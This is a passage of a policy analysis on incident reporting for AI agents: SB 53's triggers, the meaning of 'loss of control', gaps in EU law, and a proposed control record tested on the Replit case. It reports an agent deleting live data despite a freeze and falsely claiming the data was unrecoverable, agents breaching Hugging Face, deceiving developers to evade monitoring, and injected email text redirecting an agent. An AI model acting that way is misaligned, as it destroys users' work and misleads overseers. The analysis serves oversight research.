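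1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
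4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to the state's portal, where developers and members of the public can report confidentially.

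These four items are a legal minimum, so the state could add questions about control without a new law. A company that reports a loss of control already has to explain why the incident qualifies, which should at least reveal whose control it thinks failed. The answer about internal use may show whether the developer was also the deployer. But a company could meet the minimum without reporting the permission mode, the supervisor or the order of events.

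The law is also weaker than the crash order on corrections. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, whereas a carmaker that learns its system was engaged must update its report. If a developer first blames a user and later finds a failed stop command in its logs, the state might never learn of the failure.

Outsiders will see very little of this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, the summary probably won't show who or what was in control.

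### Loss of control as a trigger

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so it leaves open whose control counts and whether a person who hands a task to an agent has lost control or merely delegated it.

Other parts of the law suggest what loss of control might mean. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and, as a separate item, certain conduct, such as cyberattacks, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The separate listing suggests that legislators did not consider a model out of control just because it was unsupervised. The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control more clearly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it uses that definition for assessing risks rather than for deciding what to report.

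Suppose an agent that uses a frontier model schedules home oxygen deliveries. It cancels one by mistake, and the patient is injured. The table shows how three possible meanings of "loss of control" apply to four versions of this case. The stop button works unless otherwise noted.

| What happened | Nobody could stop the agent | The agent departed from its instructions | Nobody was supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
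| A dispatcher approved the cancellation without reading it | No | Arguable | No |
| The agent misapplied a rule overnight, while nobody was at work | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dispatcher pressed stop and the agent carried on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted text in an email redirected the agent while a dispatcher watched | No | Yes | No |

The patient's injury is the same in every case, but the developer would report one case under the first meaning, a different one under the third, and at least three under the second. A cautious lawyer could defend the narrowest meaning, so two developers with identical incidents might file very different numbers of reports.

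The developer also has to decide who was in control before it knows whether it must report. That often requires logs from the deployer, which may refuse to share them or may no longer have them. The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer could argue that they don't start until its investigation finds a loss of control, because until then it has discovered only an injury. During that investigation, the state would not know there was anything to investigate.

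The crash order avoids most of this difficulty because it requires carmakers to report a crash if it had a listed outcome and the system was engaged or alleged to be engaged. If the order had covered only crashes in which the system had "lost control" or was driving at impact, Tesla could have said the driver was in control in many of the Autopilot crashes with last-second handoffs and not reported them. NHTSA might then have missed the pattern.

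Legislators have a reason to prefer the narrower trigger. Millions of people use general-purpose models, so a law that required a report whenever someone was injured after using one would cover many cases with little relevance to safety, such as a person who burns a hand after asking a chatbot for a recipe. For agents, the law could define engagement as taking an action, through a tool, that allegedly contributed to the harm. All four oxygen cases would then qualify, and the report could describe who was in control.

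Even specialists find the category hard to apply consistently. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. One criterion called for immediate escalation whenever a developer lost control of a model, even without harm. Yet they gave only the middle rating, "alert", to the one case they listed under "loss of control", which involved an autonomous agent. Presumably they thought that someone other than the developer had lost control. Lawmakers need to specify whose loss of control a law covers.

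Gomez and colleagues also point out that most current triggers require harm to have occurred. Of California's four triggers, only the one for deceptive models doesn't require this. They argue for earlier reports when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report smallpox from the first case.

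### Incidents that the AI laws miss

Most of the agent incidents described so far would probably fall outside these laws:

| Incident | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's deleted orders (invented) | Probably not serious enough | No; nobody was injured |
| OpenClaw's deletion of a Meta director's email | Probably not serious enough | No; nobody was injured |
| The 18,697 user records exposed through a Lovable application | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No; nobody was injured |
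| The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch | Only if it met the test for deceptive models |

The last entry is surprising, because it seems that a frontier AI law should cover hundreds of agents breaking into another company. But nobody was injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The agents' use of an unsanctioned message board might count as deceiving their developer. OpenAI would then have to show either that its cybersecurity evaluation was designed to elicit that deception, which seems doubtful, or that the behaviour did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

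Other laws fill some of these gaps. If the shop were in the EU and the deleted orders included customers' names and addresses, the loss could be a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation. The shop would then have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The notice would have to describe the breach, the people affected, the likely consequences and the remedy, but it would not have to include the agent's permission mode.

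The agent's vendor might have a separate duty. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability.

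This law could cover a hijacked agent, since an attacker who planted text to redirect it might be exploiting a vulnerability. It would be less likely to cover the shop's agent, which found the wrong credential without an attacker's help. Researchers who demonstrated a flaw, as in the EchoLeak case, would not trigger the duty to report active exploitation. A vendor may therefore need to determine whose instructions the agent was following before it can tell whether it must report.

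Banks must also follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires them to report major technology failures and cyber incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they would need to file an additional AI Act report only if the incident affected fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions. Avoiding duplicate reports is sensible, but if an agent at a bank deletes customers' records, the report will go to a financial regulator on a general form for technology failures. An analyst comparing that incident with the shop's would have to find the reports in separate systems, with no common field for the agent.

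### How wide the duty should be

Dixon and Frase favour mandatory reporting of AI incidents of any severity and of near misses. One argument for a broad reporting duty is that small harms can add up. If an agent deletes data at 200 small businesses, a threshold for serious harm may exclude every case, and regulators may miss the pattern.

A threshold based on one incident's size is especially likely to miss this. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but stays below California's catastrophic thresholds. They prefer DORA's approach, which adds together incidents with the same root cause and has several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a loss of over €100,000. But incidents can only be added together if someone knows about them. If none of the 200 businesses tells anyone, only the agent's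 vendor might see the connection.

The argument for a narrow reporting duty is that reporting takes a lot of work. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 causes some harm. Companies would then file 36,500 reports a year. If each report took as long as a typical crash report, about two hours to prepare and 15 minutes to review, companies would need the equivalent of about 40 full-time employees and the regulator about five. If they also had to handle reports of near misses, and there were ten for every harmful session, they would need roughly 450 and 56. Reporting actual harm seems manageable, but reporting every near miss may not be. These numbers are invented, and the rate of harm could easily be ten times higher or lower.

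More reports can also mean that the important ones go unread. California's law takes this into account by requiring the state to review developers' reports but making review of public reports optional. This is understandable, since some public reports will be mistaken or trivial. But the person whose stop command failed may be the only one willing to report it, especially if the developer believes the user was in control.

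*Designing incident reporting systems for harms from general-purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) treats the type of incident, how far the harm went and whether reporting is compulsory as separate choices. Legislators could therefore require reports of serious harm and open a voluntary channel for near misses. Smaller harms could go into short monthly reports, as minor crashes of automated vehicles already do. For the shop's deletion, the vendor could take a few minutes to enter the agent's version, the approval rules in force and the failed stop command.

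The vendor would first have to hear about the deletion. The AI Act requires businesses that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but a small shop with an ordinary coding agent has no such duty. It might restore a backup without telling the vendor. A reporting button in the agent software could help, particularly if it automatically attached the session's permission mode and stop commands and let the shop check the report before sending it.

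## One agent incident coded in full

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a US software company, deleted the live data of an app that a customer, Jason Lemkin, was building. Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. He was "vibe coding", or describing an app in everyday language while an AI writes the code. By his account, he had told the agent to stop making changes, and he came back to find the data gone. The agent then told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore it.

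Lemkin posted about the project almost daily, Replit's chief executive responded publicly, and two incident databases have an entry on the case. But nobody seems to have published a log, so a coder has to work from a mix of good and poor evidence, as with most agent incidents.

### Alleged, confirmed and unknown

The date has to be inferred because the sources number the project's days differently. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts July 17 as day 8, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a "Day 7" post from the same date. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin discovered the deletion on day 9, which could be July 18 or 19. His post about the deletion, reproduced by The Stack, is dated July 18, so he probably discovered it that day. The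 time of the deletion is unknown. In another post, Lemkin wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", which suggests that he was away when it happened.

Most of the detail about what the agent did comes from the agent itself. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed. Its answer is weak evidence because the question was leading. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also told him that it had run "npm run db:push" because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty".

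The press coverage mostly passed over a problem with that explanation. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, this command did not empty it. An earlier command may have done so, or the agent may have misread a failed query as an empty database. The command's name doesn't show whether it deleted data. Developers often use that name for a script that changes a database's structure to match the code, which can delete data, but "npm run" starts whatever script the project has saved under that name.

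Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on July 20, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the agent's statement that it had deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it. Given Masad's post, Lemkin probably meant that the loss was not permanent.

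In the table below, "confirmed" means that Lemkin and Replit agree, and "alleged" means that the statement relies on only one of them or on the agent.

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Confirmed | Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply |
| Testing and live use shared one database | Confirmed | Lemkin's company and Replit |
| The data could be restored | Confirmed | Lemkin's post of July 19; Masad on backups |
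| A freeze was in force | Alleged | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes but not this one |
| The agent ran "npm run db:push" | Alleged | The agent's later account |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Alleged | The agent's later account, which Lemkin's company repeated |
| Lemkin was away at the time | Alleged | His post |
| What the agent was working on | Unknown | Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence, according to The Stack |
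| Who restored the data | Unknown | Accounts conflict |

The record counts need checking. Lemkin also accused the agent of producing false reports and a 4,000-record database of fictional people, so it was not a reliable source on how many real records it had deleted. The sources also disagree about the recovery, which Fortune credits to Lemkin and the Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits to Replit.

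### The AI Incident Database's entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has codes from only one taxonomy, MIT's, and a machine assigned them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident date | July 18, 2025 |
| Alleged developer and deployer | Replit, plus five labels such as "AI agent systems" |
| Allegedly harmed | SaaStr, Lemkin, users of the database, other developers using Replit |
| Main cause | AI |
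| Intent | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment |
| Type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness |

The most useful facts about control are in the free-text description, which covers the freeze, the repeated instructions and the false statement about restoring the data. The coded fields would be the same if Lemkin had approved the deletion himself. He appears only as a victim, although he was also the agent's user and supervisor. The agent used Anthropic's Claude models, according to press reports, but Anthropic does not appear.

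The description uses "reportedly" for the deletion, the fake data and the loss. This is cautious, but readers can't tell that Replit confirmed the deletion but not the rest. The entry links to five press reports, though much of their content originated in Lemkin's posts.

### The OECD and EU versions

The OECD's monitor has its own entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), with AI-generated text. It describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had his data back by July 19. It gives no autonomy level and codes the agent's tasks as content generation and "interaction support/chatbots". For a similar deletion in April 2026, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) uses "goal-driven organisation" instead of the chatbot label. A search for either of those two labels would find only one of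 the cases.

A person filling in the OECD's full framework could do better, but several criteria would still be hard to answer:

| Criterion | Reasonable entry | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the incident | Direct cause; human error; overreliance | Who was acting |
| Maximum autonomy level | High | Whether this was the setting Lemkin thought he had |
| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project | Whether the question is about Lemkin's app or Replit's agent |
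| Severity | Incident | Whether a temporary loss counts as much as a permanent one |
| Actions taken | Remediation; prevention | Who restored the data |

All three entries for the relation to the incident are defensible. Perset and colleagues count both a developer's mistake and an operator's incorrect configuration as "human error", so the label could apply to Replit for sharing one database or to Lemkin for putting real data in it. The autonomy entry is also less informative than it looks, because although the agent could change the database without asking, Lemkin had told it to ask first and may have believed that this was enough.

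The European Commission's form for high-risk systems would not apply. A coding agent for an online community is unlikely to be high-risk, and a temporary loss of data from what heise describes as a demo app is probably not serious harm to property. If Replit filled in the form anyway, it would probably enter "professional user" as the operator at the time, meaning Lemkin, who was apparently not there. The detection date would be July 18. The end date could be July 19, when the data came back, or the later date on which Replit finished separating its databases. Any other information about control would depend on what Replit chose to write in the free-text box.

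### A control record for the case

The control record below is a new synthesis that nobody has adopted or tested. Its evidence labels come partly from the US crash order, and its ordered events come from the UN's rules for vehicle recorders. It also includes the parties and settings needed to describe agent incidents.

Each entry has one of seven evidence statuses: confirmed, alleged, inferred from other facts, unknown, not recorded, withheld or not applicable. The last four are for missing answers. An entry can be marked "confirmed" only if a log supports it or parties with opposing interests agree on it.

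The identifiers come first because an investigator needs them to find everything else:

| Field | Type and permitted values | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident identifiers | One or more codes, each with its issuer | 1152, AI Incident Database | Confirmed |
| Reporter | User, operator, developer, victim or other | Other, working from public sources | Confirmed |
| Product | Name | Replit Agent | Confirmed |
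| Product release | Version number | None found | Unknown |
| Model | Name and version, one entry per model | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Alleged |
| Session | Code with its issuer | None found | Unknown |
| Credential used | Code with its issuer and owner | None found | Unknown |

The entry for the model is uncertain because heise reported that Lemkin had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet, while The Stack described a combination of the two. Neither account shows which model generated the command.

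Engineers already have formats for the missing codes. *Incident Record and Postmortem Linkage Schema*, a guide for teams that run agents, links each incident to its session, its approval and the account that carried out the action. It also includes a key that distinguishes a repeated command from a new one, which could help establish whether one command or several emptied Lemkin's database. But its example has no field for the person who was supposed to supervise.

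The next part of the record lists the parties. Each role accepts one or more names, "none" or a code for a missing answer.

| Role | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Alleged |
| Maker of the agent software | Replit | Confirmed |
| Deployer | SaaStr; Replit, for the connection to the database | Inferred |
| User and supervisor | Jason Lemkin | Confirmed |
| Database host | Neon | Inferred |
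| Sub-agent | None found | Unknown |
| Outsider who redirected the agent | None | Inferred |

Two organisations share the deployer role because Lemkin put the agent to work and Replit's platform connected it to live data. If the form allowed only one name, the coder would have to choose between them. Neon, a database company, probably hosted this database, because it describes how its technology restores a Replit app's code and data together.

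The autonomy setting is the part with the most to add to the existing entries:

| Field | Type and permitted values | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule in force | Every change, some changes, none, or read-only | None for this action | Inferred |
| Who chose the rule | Party and date | Replit, as the product's normal behaviour | Inferred |
| Limits the software enforced | List | None that protected the live data | Confirmed |
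| Limits stated as instructions | Text and author | Make no changes without permission; show every change first (Lemkin) | Alleged |
| Environment intended for the agent | Test, development or live | Development | Confirmed |
| Environment reached | Test, development or live | Live | Confirmed |
| Supervisor's last action | Time and action | None found | Unknown |

Lemkin had little choice of mode. SaaStr complains in its own account that Replit had no mode for planning without changing code. Replit later added a planning mode and named the existing mode "Build", according to posts collected by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

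The control timeline then puts the events in order:

| Time | Event | Controller | Handoff and result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July 18 | Lemkin orders a freeze | Lemkin | Interruption: failed | Alleged |
| Unknown | Something sets the agent working again | Unknown | Delegation: unknown | Unknown |
| By July 18 | The agent deletes live data | Agent | None | Confirmed |
| July 18 | Lemkin finds the data missing | Lemkin | None | Alleged |
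| By July 19 | The agent tells Lemkin that recovery is impossible | Lemkin | None | Alleged |
| July 19 | A rollback restores the data | Lemkin or Replit | Unknown | Confirmed, except for who did it |
| July 20 | The agent changes code during another freeze | Agent | Interruption: failed | Alleged |

The gap in the second row is the most important. An agent that works through a chat normally acts after its user sends a message, so either an earlier task was still running or Lemkin had written to it again. SaaStr explains that a planning mode would have let the company keep asking questions during the freeze. Lemkin may therefore have kept talking to the agent in a mode that let it make changes, in which case the deletion might have followed a harmless question.

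The agent's false statement about recovery belongs in the timeline because it discouraged Lemkin from using the control he had, even though it did not transfer control. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Masad attributed the agent's mistake to missing internal documents.

The last field links the incident to exposure, recorded as a number with a unit, a period and a source. Here the entry is "unknown". The most useful figure would be the number of Replit sessions that month in which an agent could reach live data. Lemkin reported $607.70 in extra charges after three and a half days, so Replit clearly meters its customers' usage and could probably produce a figure of this kind. His own hundred hours with the agent are not a substitute, because they don't show how many other customers had no trouble.

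### Three queries

Readers should be able to use a record like this to answer questions that have no field of their own, such as whether a person could have stopped the deletion. That requires somebody who was watching, could see the command, had a working way to stop it and had enough time. If any of these four conditions was not met, the answer is "no". By Lemkin's account he was away, so the answer is "probably not", with "alleged" as its evidence status. If a log showed him at the screen, the answer would become "unknown", since no source describes the stop button or how long the command took. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, nine seconds might have been too short even for somebody who was watching.

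The same query should cover whether the agent's action could be undone. In the Replit case, a person could undo the deletion until at least July 19, and did. If a database recorded only whether someone could have stopped the agent, this case would look as bad as one in which the backups were also lost.

Whether the setting permitted the deletion depends on whether "setting" means the software or Lemkin's instructions. The software permitted it, because nothing blocked the agent from changing live data. Lemkin's instructions did not, if his account is right. He reported warning the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the software did not enforce those warnings. If a query returned only "yes", the agent would look obedient, while "no" would suggest that it had broken through a barrier.

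Several parties could have prevented the harm:

| Party | What it could have done | Evidence that this was feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate the databases, enforce freezes, offer a planning mode | It began separating databases within days and later added the mode |
| Lemkin | Keep real data out of an experimental app | SaaStr half-accepts blame for assuming that the databases were separate |
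| Anthropic | Train the model to follow such instructions more reliably | None specific to this case |

The evidence is strongest for Replit, because its repairs show what it was able to build. The record doesn't settle whether Replit was at fault for not making them sooner. The query also shouldn't rank the parties by how many measures each could have taken, since the list of measures depends on what the press happened to ask about.

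A similar incident today would be recorded differently because of Replit's fix. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now has its own database, separate from the one used during development. But when the user publishes a new version, any changes the agent made to the development database's structure, including deleted tables, are also made to the live database. The harmful step could therefore be the user's click on "publish", and the timeline would need to show what the user saw before clicking.

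### A short core

Few people would fill in all of these fields after an incident, and most would not know the answers. The first report should therefore require only the core fields and leave the rest for a later investigation.

| Part | First report | Later investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Incident, product, release, session | Model, credentials, recent changes to the software |
| Parties | User, deployer, maker of the agent software | All other roles |
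| Setting | Approval rule in force; environment intended and reached | Who chose the rule, other limits, supervision |
| Timeline | Controller at the harmful action; any attempt to stop the agent and its result; dates of the action and its discovery | Every other event, with the text of any approvals |
| Exposure | None | Sessions and actions under the same setting |

The core has 14 entries, each with an evidence status. For the Replit case, public sources support 11 of them. The missing three are the release, the session and the date of the deletion. Replit's software should have been able to supply all three. According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators may also need organisational records later, such as documented safeguards and the routes for escalating a decision.

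A reporting button in the agent software could fill in most of the 14 core entries, leaving the user to describe what went wrong and dispute any automatic entry. If people had to type all 14, companies may object that this is a burden, and the complaint would be fair, particularly from a small business that only wants its data back. The later fields take much more work because somebody has to find and read logs. A regulator should ask for them only after serious harm, or when several first reports show the same pattern.

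The objection about false precision is harder to answer. A table can make a few screenshots look like the findings of an investigation, and a researcher who downloads a thousand records may count the entries and drop the evidence column. Evidence labels reduce this risk but do not remove it. A database could also publish every total twice, once with all entries and once with only confirmed ones. In the Replit case, "agent in control" would count toward both totals, but "failed attempt to stop the agent" would count only toward the first.

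The record should avoid false precision. The timeline uses "by July 18" because no source supports a specific hour. The record has no overall score for autonomy or blame, and it should also leave out the agent's rating of its own mistake. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent to rate the mistake's severity, and it answered 95 out of 100.

### Testing whether two coders agree

Before anyone adopts these fields, a pilot could test them with two coders and about 40 incidents. The organisers would save the same set of sources for each incident, since web pages change, and remove any codes that a database had already assigned. The OECD's text on PocketOS, for example, describes the deletion as the agent's "autonomous decision". The coders would practise on a few other cases, then work alone, without discussing their answers.

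The set should include incidents that look alike but may differ in who was in control. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the live systems and backups of DataTalks.Club while moving a website to a new server. The AI Incident Database links the Replit case to one in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a series of commands. The set also needs some incidents where a person approved the harmful action, some where an outsider hijacked the agent, and some where somebody stopped the agent in time.

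The organisers would calculate Cohen's kappa separately for each field. Suppose they get these results for the approval rule, simplified to three values:

| | Coder B: approval needed | Coder B: not needed | Coder B: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: approval needed | 8 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Coder A: not needed | 1 | 13 | 2 | 16 |
| Coder A: unknown | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 14 | 40 |

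The coders agree on 30 of the 40 incidents, so the observed agreement, *pₒ*, is 0.75. Multiplying the two coders' totals for each value, adding the products and dividing by 40² gives the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*: (12 × 10 + 16 × 16 + 12 × 14) / 1,600 = 0.34. Kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), or about 0.62.

In 8 of the 10 disputed incidents, one coder chose "unknown" and the other chose an answer. When both gave an answer, they agreed on 21 of 23 incidents, and kappa rises to 0.82. The coders mostly understand the field in the same way but disagree about how much evidence an answer requires. The organisers should therefore rewrite the rule for choosing "unknown" and keep the other definitions.

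The controller field should be tested on a set with many incidents in which a person was acting. If both coders name the agent in 37 of the 40 incidents and a person in one, and disagree on the other two, they agree 95% of the time, but kappa is only 0.47.

Forty incidents give only a rough estimate of kappa. For the approval rule, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and halving the width of that range would take about 160 incidents. The organisers should choose a pass mark, perhaps 0.6, before they see the results. They should test any rewritten field on new incidents, since the coders will remember the old ones. They should also time the coders, because nobody yet knows how long a control record takes to complete.
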